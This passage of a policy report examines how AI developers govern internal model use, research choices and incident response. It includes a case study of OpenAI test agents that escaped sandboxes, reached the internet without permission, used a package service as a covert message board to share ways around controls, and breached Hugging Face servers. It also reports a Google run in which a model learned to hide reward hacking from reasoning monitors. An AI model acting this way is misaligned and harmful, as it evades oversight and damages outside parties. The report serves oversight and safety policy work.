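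A clearer rule could start the 30-day period when staff first get general access to a model more capable than any for which the company has published an analysis. Anthropic would then have had to publish by 26 March. It would still have written the analysis itself, but an inspector could have checked the start date in the company's records. Anthropic's freedom to choose the start date is therefore easy to remove, unlike its discretion over how to interpret an incident.

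### What other developers disclose

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, surveyed several developers about internal use of their models. When asked how much safety testing it required before broad internal use, xAI chose "No formal risk management requirements", although it kept records of internal use for at least 30 days. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI reported formal requirements that were less strict than those for release.

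OpenAI referred to its safety framework instead of choosing an option. It expected to need extra safeguards during development for models at the Critical level or forecast to reach it, and said it had none. It therefore named no safeguard that applied to the models its staff were using at the time. OpenAI gave the same answer later that year, before Astra reached the Critical level in 2026.

The Future of Life Institute's later survey covered five developers. One said it required the same effort for internal use as for release, and another said it had no formal requirements. One company said outside safety tests came before broad internal use, one said they came after, and one had completed only certain tests beforehand. Another answer described a "nuanced rigorous approach" to safeguards that varied with the product and its use, which gives outsiders little to check.

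The companies described their own practices, and a formal requirement may be weak or poorly followed. Still, their answers show that, without a common rule, developers adopted very different procedures for the same decision. Some of the variation may reflect culture, but some may reflect company size, resources or how dangerous each company's models were.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed more by late 2026. OpenAI's safeguards for internal use include alignment tests and close monitoring, while Google DeepMind requires a review before high-risk uses once a model reaches certain thresholds. Reviewers can consider how staff want to use a model, but they may miss a danger that emerges from a use nobody considered risky. Monitoring can catch this kind of danger, but only after the model has started to act.

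### Who should approve internal use?

Stix and colleagues propose two dedicated bodies, an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board. These would supervise decisions about internal use and enforce the company's policies through technical monitoring and human review. Each employee's level of access would depend on what they needed. The company would also write a system card before using a model internally and share critical safety information with selected staff and government agencies.

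The proposal draws on industries that work with dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides, where controls can apply before a product reaches the market. Stix and colleagues address it to AI companies, but say they do so because of the limited scope of their work, not because they think companies are the best place to intervene.

At Anthropic, research leaders reviewed the recommendation on Mythos Preview. They had reason to want the model in use, since it could speed up their own departments' work. A board with no research targets would have had less to lose from a delay. But such a board would probably still have approved its use in February, because the evidence at the time was mostly reassuring.

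The board might have mattered more in the following weeks. It could have approved the model for two weeks with limited permissions and then required a new decision based on what monitoring had found. After the first serious incidents, people other than the employees who relied on the model would have helped decide whether to keep using it.

Such a board's independence would depend on its members. Executives responsible for the next product launch would be under the same pressures, while outsiders would rely on staff to tell them what the model had done. A law could require outside members and give them direct access to monitoring records, but they would still see only the behaviour that the monitoring recorded or that an employee thought worth reporting.

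## Company records: choosing which capabilities to research

Long before Anthropic's 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview, people at the company had decided what the model should be good at, what it would learn from and which behaviour training would reward. If a developer never builds a dangerous ability, nobody later has to test for it, guard against it or decide whether staff may use it. Choosing what to research is therefore a safety decision, made before any evaluation or release rule applies. It is also hard to undo, because even if a company withdraws a model, its researchers remember how they built it, and some will move to competitors.

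Developers may have limited control over which dangerous abilities get built. Some emerge unintentionally alongside useful ones, and a rival may build whatever a careful company avoids. If the rival is six months behind, holding back delays the danger by only six months, though defenders could use that time to repair software. Rules that bound every developer would address the problem of rivals but not that of unintended abilities.

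A company can choose which capability to aim for, which training data and method to use, or how to divide staff and computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. There is little public evidence about any of these choices. Developers publish what their models can do but rarely disclose which projects they turned down.

### OpenAI's target: an automated researcher

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has set two goals, which Kwon and Casper cite: an AI system that could do the work of a research intern by September 2026, and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

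OpenAI's safety framework treats much the same ability as a danger. Under the 2025 version, a model that could fully automate AI research would reach the Critical threshold for self-improvement. Thresholds usually exist to catch side effects that a developer doesn't want, but OpenAI's leaders would presumably be disappointed if their models never came close to this one. An automated researcher might stay below the threshold if people still had to choose its questions, but someone at OpenAI would have to judge whether it did, after the company had spent years on the project.

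Such a system could also work on safety, which is a good reason to want one. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi quotes a commenter who was shocked by how much AI agents had sped up the best alignment and interpretability researchers. The commenter used to think slowing AI down was pointless but now believes an extra six months might be decisive.

Progress towards the goal is uneven. By June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Four months later, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of it. Both can be true because faster coding shortens only part of a project. If writing code takes a fifth of a project's time and AI does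 it ten times faster, the project still takes 82 per cent as long as before.

Kwon and Casper point out that when a company uses its best models to speed up research, its private choices also determine which products the public gets and when. A regulator that waits until the company releases those products acts after these choices have been made.

### Moonshot's training data

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, lets anyone download its models' weights. In October 2026 it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it made by giving an earlier model, Kimi K3, much more reinforcement learning. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes joint training across "hundreds of downstream domains".

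As this training grew, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot traced the ability to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Maier writes that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack. That description is generous, since the training included security tasks, but Moonshot apparently did not set out to build a hacking model.

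For the public release, Moonshot removed the security data from both stages and kept the general programming tasks. It then measured the effect by testing the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives scores for two other models on the same test.

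| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro with the security data | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Removing the data doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. Much of the rest probably came from general programming skill, which Moonshot could not remove without ruining the product.

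Moonshot said it did not want a freely available model to extend the limits of cyberattack ability. It said K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and that open models help defenders check old software. The argument about defenders has some force. The comparison with closed models is weaker, because a closed model's developer can block an attacker's account, but nobody can recall downloaded weights. Anyone with the weights can also retrain the model on security material, which may restore some of the ability it lost.

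Training data matters more for an open model because other safeguards may be weak. When British and American government institutes tested K3, its safeguards did not block attempts to develop attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Maier suggests asking other developers to publish the same comparison. A law could require it, though developers would have to do some extra training. Outsiders would still need access to both versions to check the result, and Moonshot published the weights of only one.

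### Google's training method

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour. Google does not penalise a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, support this policy with evidence from a training run that accidentally applied such a penalty.

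The run was small and did not contribute to any public model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reproduces Google's figures on reward hacking, which means earning a high score through a shortcut the designers did not intend, such as writing a program that passes its tests without doing its job.

- Features of the model's solutions that Google associates with reward hacking became 26 per cent more common.
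- Words about hacking became 61 per cent less common in the written reasoning.
- The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26 per cent, from 1,000 to 1,260, the number that the model left unmentioned would rise from 112 to about 459, and someone who relied on the reasoning would miss four times as many. A model can avoid the penalty by hacking less or by mentioning it less, and this one evidently learned to mention it less. In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start.

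Rewards can also encourage dangerous behaviour directly, as happened at OpenAI when training rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. Google's example is subtler because the method affected whether anyone could detect the behaviour. A poor choice during training can make a later safety test misleading without the testers knowing. Cheng adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the test for that ability did not yet exist.

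This is the easiest of the four kinds of choice to put into a rule. Lawmakers could forbid developers from giving the reasoning to the software that assigns rewards, except in controlled experiments, and an inspector could check the code. But Google applied its penalty by accident, so a ban would have helped only if someone had also checked that the run complied. One small run is also weak grounds for a permanent ban, since researchers might later find a safe way to train on reasoning.

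### Staff and computing power

The best-known figure for the share of resources given to safety research comes from a pledge OpenAI made in July 2023. It promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a team studying how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team's two leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that the team never received the promised share.

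OpenAI could have kept its promise while the team's share of its computing power shrank, because the 20 per cent applied to a fixed amount. If the company's total computing power grew tenfold, the team's share would fall to 2 per cent.

A rule requiring a minimum share for safety research would also have to define what counts. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. The monitoring that OpenAI added in 2026 is a large safety expense but not necessarily research. A company under pressure to reach a quota could relabel work it was already doing as safety research.

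thezvi thinks all the leading developers invest far too little in alignment and would benefit commercially from doing more. Without comparable figures, outsiders cannot test this. In November 2026, Cheng noticed that Anthropic's published Frontier Safety Roadmap contained no goal for alignment. That is worth asking about, but the roadmap covers only some of the company's priorities, so the omission does not show how much Anthropic spends.

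### How the United States oversees dangerous biology

The closest existing system for controlling which research gets done is American oversight of dual-use biology, meaning work that could advance medicine but also help an attacker. It grew out of a dispute in 2011, when two laboratories with American funding altered the H5N1 bird flu virus to spread through the air between ferrets. A government advisory board examined the work when the scientists were ready to publish, too late to decide whether anyone should do it.

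A 2012 policy was meant to move the decision earlier with two lists. The first list had 15 agents and toxins, including Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. The second had seven experimental effects, such as making an agent spread more easily or resist treatment. A project needed extra review if it involved an agent on the first list and might produce an effect on the second.

In May 2024, the Biden administration published a replacement that covered more agents. The scientist leading a project would first compare it with the lists. A committee at the scientist's institution would review that assessment, and the funding agency would have to approve a plan for reducing the risk. If scientists could reasonably expect a project to make a potential pandemic pathogen more dangerous, a federal department would review it too.

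On 5 May 2025, the day before this policy took effect, President Trump ordered officials to replace it. The order also suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which broadly means work that makes a pathogen more harmful. Officials had 120 days to write the new policy and missed the deadline. Meanwhile, the National Institutes of Health suspended dozens of studies, including some on tuberculosis.

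Nobody can count the outbreaks this oversight has prevented, so its success is hard to judge, but its weaknesses are easier to see. Reviewers at the federal health department considered only a handful of projects in the five years after a 2017 framework introduced departmental review. In 2023, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the department had no clear standard for which dangerous results scientists should "reasonably" anticipate. The oversight also works largely through federal funding, so it has less influence over private laboratories.

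Officials also have to rely on scientists to report surprises. The National Institutes of Health decided that a project on bat coronaviruses, run partly in Wuhan by the nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance, did not need departmental review. It did require immediate notice if an altered virus grew more than ten times as much as the original. In 2021, the agency told Congress that an altered virus had made mice sicker and that EcoHealth had not reported this promptly. EcoHealth disputed the accusation. (The agency also said that the viruses in the experiment were too distantly related to the one behind the pandemic to have caused it.)

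### Would similar oversight work for AI?

A biologist's research proposal usually names an organism and an experiment, and a funder can reject it. An AI developer pays for its own research, and one training run may cover hundreds of subjects. If Moonshot had submitted a plan to make K3 better at programming, a reviewer checking it against a list of forbidden goals might have found no reason to object.

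Reviewers of biology research can ask what a change to a known virus is likely to do, although the results can still be unexpected. In 2001, Australian scientists trying to make mice infertile reported that they had accidentally created a mousepox virus that killed vaccinated mice. AI developers, by contrast, deliberately seek general ability, and they often discover dangerous capabilities by testing the finished model.

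Banning a research goal would avoid some of this difficulty. In October 2025, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe and strong public support. More than 50,000 people had endorsed the letter when the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Such a ban would apply to a company's choice of what to research, but officials would need to recognise a superintelligence project before it succeeded, and a company could describe the same work as building a better programmer.

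Critics of research controls have good evidence from biology that broad definitions restrict useful work. A ban on security data would deprive defenders of tools, and a ban on training models to misbehave would stop safety researchers from studying misbehaviour. Reviewers would also see trade secrets, and companies might move sensitive projects to countries with weaker rules.

Without controls, the people who choose a research direction are often the ones who gain most if it succeeds, and outsiders may learn of it only after the company has spent the money. Lawmakers could require developers to notify a regulator confidentially before starting certain projects, without waiting for permission. This rule would suit projects with a stated goal, such as building an automated AI researcher, which OpenAI has already announced as a goal. For general training runs, a developer could instead forecast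 which dangerous abilities might improve and report any that exceeded the forecast. But its own staff would still write the forecast, and they would also need to look for abilities that nobody had predicted.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026, employees of the leading developers asked for outside help in choosing how fast to automate AI research. Their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", warns that AI's capabilities could grow "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". It describes each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

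The signatories wanted the means to slow down later, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list on 28 July, when it had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. It had 1,224 when thezvi reproduced the full text the next day.

Some of the people asking for a way to slow this work had real power over research plans at companies pursuing it, among them OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Their position is consistent if they believe that stopping alone would only give the lead to someone else. It also lets them express concern without giving anything up.

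The letter is weaker evidence about ordinary staff. thezvi quotes a rough count, based on employee numbers from LinkedIn, in which signatories made up 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. The differences could partly reflect culture, but also who circulated the letter and where. Employees who did not sign may have disagreed with it, been afraid to sign or never seen it.

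Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies catastrophic risks from AI, criticised the letter for understating the danger. He doubts that security measures or oversight could control an AI system that is rapidly improving itself. thezvi agrees that the wording is soft but thinks this allowed people with very different views to sign.

Several signatories explained why the companies could not settle the matter themselves. Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentioned antitrust law, which can prohibit competitors from agreeing to limit their output. Jason Wolfe, also of OpenAI, wanted to start with more transparency about training, internal deployment and the pace of progress, because the public cannot make democratic decisions without that information.

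In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind what they called the three strongest state laws on frontier AI wrote that coordinated efforts to pace development were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. They urged the companies to work together. California's and New York's laws do not let officials order a slowdown.

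## A case study of ignored warnings: OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Some OpenAI staff had seen agents misbehave in a related way more than six weeks earlier. Their decisions during those weeks show how one developer handled early warning signs when the law left the response largely to the company.

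Most of what the public knows about those decisions comes from OpenAI, which published a 37-page technical report on 26 August. It records what staff decided and when, but very little about why. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the agents for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The most important human decisions came before that.

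### The sequence of events

OpenAI trains and tests its models in sandboxes, which are isolated computer environments. It did not intend agents in many of these sandboxes to use the internet or communicate with one another. On 12 May, an agent could not find a file, so it left a note requesting it in a shared service that supplied software packages. Other agents found such notes and added their own. The service became an improvised message board, where agents also shared ways around OpenAI's controls.

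- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and found that the agents were using the message board. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
- Late on 4 July, heavy activity by agents made the shared service crash. An alert the next day led responders to discover that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, closed the weaknesses it knew about and rebuilt it.
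- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. By the end of 8 July, agents had reached the internet again and set up a new message board.
- From 11 to 13 July, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected its own data.
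- On 19 July, another security alert led OpenAI to stop the tests. It connected its agents with the breach on 20 July and told the public on 21 July.

A company can fail to act on a warning in four ways: nobody notices it, those who notice it misread it, those who understand it don't tell the people in charge, or nobody stops the dangerous activity. All four happened at OpenAI, at different times. Each needs a different remedy. Better monitoring, for example, does little good if staff already know about a problem and don't report it.

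| Period | Did staff notice? | Did they see what it meant? | Did the leaders handling security incidents know? | Did the activity stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Yes | Apparently not | Not about the message board, even by 5 July | No |
| 27 June | Yes | Only in part | Not about the message board | No |
| 4–7 July | Yes, after the crash | They found the break-in but not the importance of the messages | They knew of the break-in | Yes, for about two days |
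| 8–18 July | No | No | No | No |

### Late May: staff saw the signs but leaders did not hear

The internal team had the first chance to raise an alarm. WIRED asked OpenAI why employees who knew about the message board had apparently not told the executives responsible for security. A spokesperson repeated that, in hindsight, the company could have responded earlier. The team may have thought the behaviour was harmless or assumed that someone else was dealing with it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) mentions a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general, which might eventually reveal more.

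OpenAI could have written a simple rule requiring staff to stop any run in which agents reached the internet without permission, and to tell the head of security within 24 hours. To apply it, staff would have needed to know which runs had permission. OpenAI's restrictions varied by task, and it had deliberately given one experiment in May internet access through a controlled service. Someone who saw the traffic but did not know the settings might have stopped a legitimate run. OpenAI could have avoided many of these false alarms by recording each run's permissions where responders could check them.

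Reporting an unusual event takes much less time than halting a run. If staff see 100 such events in a week and a security team spends ten minutes on each report, the team needs about 17 hours. If each event instead halts a run for a day, researchers lose 100 days of running time. A company can therefore ask staff to report events that are much too minor to justify a halt.

Somebody must still recognise what to report. A rule about internet access is easy to write because OpenAI already knew it did not want these agents online, but before May few people would have thought to write one about agents leaving each other notes in a software store. OpenAI concluded that agents can misbehave in new ways that do not fit the usual categories of safety or security incident.

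### 27 June: the decision not to stop

By the end of June, the responders had traced the alert to a particular test and found the message board. The misbehaviour was real, and they had to judge whether it was serious. Agents in ExploitGym are supposed to attack software, so the responders may have thought it natural for them to probe their surroundings too. The responders also seem not to have known that agents had gained administrator-level control of the shared service the evening before.

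Under a rule that staff must stop a test when agents act outside their sandbox, staff would have had to stop this one that day. The delay would probably have been short, since OpenAI's interruption in July lasted only about two days. After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks. If we count only these delays and treat each lost day as equal, a two-day stop was worth making if it had at least a one-in-seven chance of preventing the incident. A day without training is probably a greater loss than a day without tests, and the incident also harmed Hugging Face, so an even smaller chance would have been enough.

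The on-call staff could not have known that a two-week pause was at stake. Executives can consider such losses when they write a rule, so an engineer handling an alert does not have to estimate them. But stopping one test might not have prevented the breach, because other copies of the model could have kept learning the same habits in training.

### 4 to 7 July: restarting too soon

In July, OpenAI stopped, taking the compromised service offline and revoking the agents' credentials, so a rule requiring a stop after a serious break-in would have made little difference. OpenAI's mistake was to restart without understanding how the agents had learned to behave this way.

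The leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board or understand why the messages mattered. OpenAI reported the weakness to the software's maker and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the messages. But the repair did not change the models, and the agents that created the second message board came from a model that had trained while the first board existed.

The online commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* treats these failures to act on and share what staff knew as the worst part of the affair. Its author is astonished that OpenAI restarted, apparently without wondering how so many agents had learned of the same weakness. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote in a post quoted by WIRED that the company's theory that day was "wildly different from what we know now".

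OpenAI could have required a named executive to approve every restart after a break-in. The executive might well have approved this one, because leaders had not been told about the messages. A more useful rule would have required responders to look up earlier alerts about the same system and talk to the people who had handled them. This might have delayed the tests by a day or two, but the responders should then have learned of the 27 June finding. Someone would still have had to realise that the notes between agents mattered more than the crash.

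### 8 to 21 July: nobody was watching

After the restart, OpenAI's staff noticed nothing unusual for 11 days. The company already monitored models' written reasoning during many training runs and most of its staff's work with coding agents, but not during these tests. Jake Williams of the security firm Hunter Strategy asked in WIRED why OpenAI had not been monitoring the tests if it had signs that agents were attacking the shared service. Lawmakers or executives could easily have required monitoring of every such test. Compliance would have taken more computing power but little judgment.

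Incident-reporting deadlines would not have helped, because they usually start when a company discovers an incident, and OpenAI announced its involvement one day after discovering it. European reporting duties might not have applied to an internal model anyway, a doubt The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* also raises.

A time limit for stopping the tests would have helped on 19 July. The security alert came at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, some of which belonged to the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. OpenAI later adopted a rule of pausing after 30 minutes of doubt. If that rule had been in place and someone had received the alert at once, responders would have paused the tests more than two hours before the theft, even without understanding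 what the agents were doing.

### OpenAI's verdict, and what it found in training

OpenAI published two versions of its judgment of the early signals on the same day. Its technical report said that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response", while a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), said that they "should have". Only the second wording is an admission of fault. The shorter account also acknowledges that weaknesses in how staff responded to warnings and passed them on contributed to the incident.

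OpenAI found another cause in its own training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original program was stored, copied the program and received a reward. Other agents were rewarded for probing their surroundings when the proper tools were missing or broken. This behaviour became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack.

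The events of late May were therefore a sign of both weak security and what the models were learning. Closing the leak addressed only the security problem. To address what the models were learning, someone would have had to ask which behaviour the training was rewarding. OpenAI answered that question only after the breach, when it reviewed millions of past runs.

A rule against rewarding break-ins would have been easy to write but harder to apply. OpenAI says its training runs are so large that it struggles to ensure every task can be solved as intended. It also says users often want an agent to find an unexpected shortcut, which makes it difficult to separate acceptable shortcuts from unacceptable ones. Some ExploitGym tasks may have had no legitimate solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed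 on the message board.

### Was this a failure of priorities?

IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) focuses on how OpenAI handled its alerts. Others blame the priorities of the company's leaders. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, had emailed top executives months before the breach. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures. Marcus (2026) reproduces the opening of the article in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*.

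OpenAI employees warned the executives, who decided to carry on, so a duty to report upward would have achieved nothing here. The warning concerned the same kind of gap that later kept OpenAI from noticing the breach. Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, concludes that a greedy company made a bad choice and that its management should go.

The evidence for that conclusion has limits. The employees spoke anonymously, and they warned about monitoring in general, not about messages between agents. The model that did most of the damage was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so a release date does not directly explain why OpenAI ran its tests so loosely. But it was also testing GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial product, in the same way.

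According to 杨's *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), a Chinese summary of the *Times* article, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company takes every security report and concern seriously and has dedicated channels for raising them. The summary also includes the opinion of Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the security firm Abundant Security, that OpenAI had grown extremely fast and cared more about beating its competitors than about strengthening its systems. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) traces such complaints to before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. If staff had raised similar concerns for four years, one overloaded team in May is not a sufficient explanation.

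OpenAI also had a written policy that required it to pause development of models that reached a certain level of danger. Days after the company disclosed the breach, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that experts thought the models might have reached that level. But the policy left OpenAI to decide whether they had.

### How much is clear only in hindsight?

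Warning signs are easy to pick out once the outcome is known, and OpenAI and Stuckey both make this point. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, can see how a company might miss that a tiny share of its agents were leaving messages in file names. One of the outside investigators titled a personal account *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

The objection is strong because odd events are common in large experiments. Suppose a company sees 200 of them in a year and one leads to a breach. An investigator who starts from the breach will find that one event and may never hear of the other 199, but an engineer who sees one of the 200 has no way to tell whether it will lead to a breach. At those odds, stopping every time makes sense only if a breach does more than 200 times as much harm as a stop. The two weeks that OpenAI lost would not justify stopping every time, but the possible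 harm to outsiders might.

The argument that OpenAI's mistakes are obvious only in hindsight is weaker for late May than for the restart in July. At least two groups of OpenAI employees noticed the messages, though Willison describes how staff might miss them. In late May, staff also saw the agents reach the internet, which OpenAI had already decided they should not do. They didn't need to predict an attack on Hugging Face to see that something was wrong. At the time of the July restart, leaders lacked a crucial fact because their own colleagues had not passed it on.

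OpenAI attributes the breach to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports a similar incident earlier in the year, in which a group of OpenAI's agents took over an outside website and used it as a message board. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had published the story. Because agents improvised a message board in both cases, the breach looks less like a freak event.

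### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI shut down almost all use of the model behind the attack by 23 July and stopped its training two days later. Staff then found one more version, which they shut down on 29 July. During the pause in training, OpenAI moved staff to safety and security work. It reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research".

OpenAI now monitors the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. If staff cannot show that a severe alert is false, work should stop within an hour. That would have been fast enough for the attack on Hugging Face, where agents took almost 13 hours to go from compromising one machine to controlling several clusters. OpenAI is also building tools to shut down every test of a given type at once, and to end a test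 automatically if nobody answers an alert.

OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate may be optimistic, because the company used what it had learned from the incident to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour. Employees had also seen the first signs about six weeks before the breach, so faster monitoring software would not have fixed every failure.

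To address those other failures, OpenAI is writing a procedure for suspected misalignment. It will list the kinds of behaviour staff must report, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and set a response for each level of severity. It will also name the teams that must take part and specify who may stop a run, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart. If OpenAI had used such a procedure in June, the responders would have had to report the message board, and leaders would probably have known about it in July.

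Much will depend on how staff interpret "false positive". On 27 June, the responders confirmed that the activity was real and still thought the test could continue. Under the new rule, someone who reasoned the same way could call an alert false because hacking is normal in a hacking test. OpenAI could close this gap by defining an alert as false only if the activity did not happen or someone had authorised it in advance. Staff would then have to pause more tests for behaviour that turned out to be harmless. They would still have to judge how severe an alert was, and the next incident may not resemble anything on the list.

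The procedure also relies on employees being willing to speak up. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team, two of whom had worked on the investigation of the breach. In a joint letter quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), the three wrote that the company's communications about the dismissals were making colleagues "afraid to speak". OpenAI said that all three had broken its rules on handling information, and did not link the dismissals to the breach or to their contact with METR. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Even if OpenAI had good grounds, employees who do not know them may decide it is safer to keep quiet.

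### Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic

That summer, Anthropic's models also breached three outside organisations and, according to Axios, Meta disclosed hacks of real systems by models it was testing before release. These breaches weaken any explanation that relies only on OpenAI's culture. Several companies were giving hacking tests to increasingly capable agents, and several had underestimated what the agents could do.

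According to the Chinese summary of the *Times* article, OpenAI had the largest number of worrying incidents, and experts considered some of them the most troubling. That could reflect a weaker safety culture, or OpenAI may have found more incidents because it ran more tests or examined its records more thoroughly. To compare the cultures of OpenAI and Anthropic, an investigator would need to know whether Anthropic's staff also saw early signs, whom they told and how quickly anyone acted. They would also need to examine warnings at both companies that led to no breach, including those where somebody stopped a test.

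## Outside reviews and ratings of developers' judgment

Independent researchers can check a developer's safety decisions by rating the documents it publishes. They can also examine its records and question its staff, but they currently need the developer's consent to do so.

### Rating the safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores all twelve published frameworks. The researchers did this work for SaferAI, which assesses how AI companies manage risk. They based their 65 criteria on established practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and divided them into four equally weighted groups. One criterion requires a company to state the most risk it will accept, which it could express as a number of deaths.

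A framework that never mentions a subject scores 0 per cent for it. A bare mention scores 10 per cent, a partial treatment 25, a moderate one 50, and more detailed treatments score higher. Firm promises such as "we will" score higher than discretionary ones such as "we may consider". The table shows the results for seven of the companies.

| Company | Governance | Safeguards | Analysing risks | Identifying risks | Overall |
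|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 11% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Median of all twelve | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% | 18% |
| Best mark on every criterion | 75% | 54% | 28% | 47% | 51% |

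Most companies leave it unclear who makes the final decision or who can veto it. They tend to write that they "may consider" serious steps such as pausing development, or will take them "as appropriate", so nobody can show that a company has broken such a promise. Several also measure a model's risk against the risk from competitors' models. Stelling and colleagues worry that this could let the whole industry lower its standards together.

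The median score for having a dedicated risk executive was 0 per cent, and only Anthropic documents a similar position. Seven companies also scored 0 on internal audit, in which employees check whether other teams follow the company's procedures. All twelve scored 10 per cent or less on having a process for discovering kinds of danger not already on their lists. The message board that OpenAI's agents improvised in 2026 was a danger of this kind.

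Companies also tend to promise to develop safeguards later instead of naming them now. OpenAI did this for Critical cyber capability and had to revise its framework once Astra might have reached that level. Stelling and colleagues accept that postponing the choice may be sensible while the technology is uncertain, but outsiders then have nothing to assess until the danger is close.

The marks are low partly because the benchmark comes from industries with decades of practice. A company can also lose marks for admitting that nobody yet knows which safeguard will work. But uncertainty is a poor excuse for the gaps in governance, because naming the person who can stop a launch requires no new science.

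For the same reason, companies can earn governance marks easily. If a company with median scores copied its competitors' best governance provisions, its governance score, which makes up a quarter of the total, would rise by 55 points. Its overall score would rise from 18 to about 32 per cent, almost level with OpenAI's, even though the company would not have improved its testing or protections.

### What a document score misses

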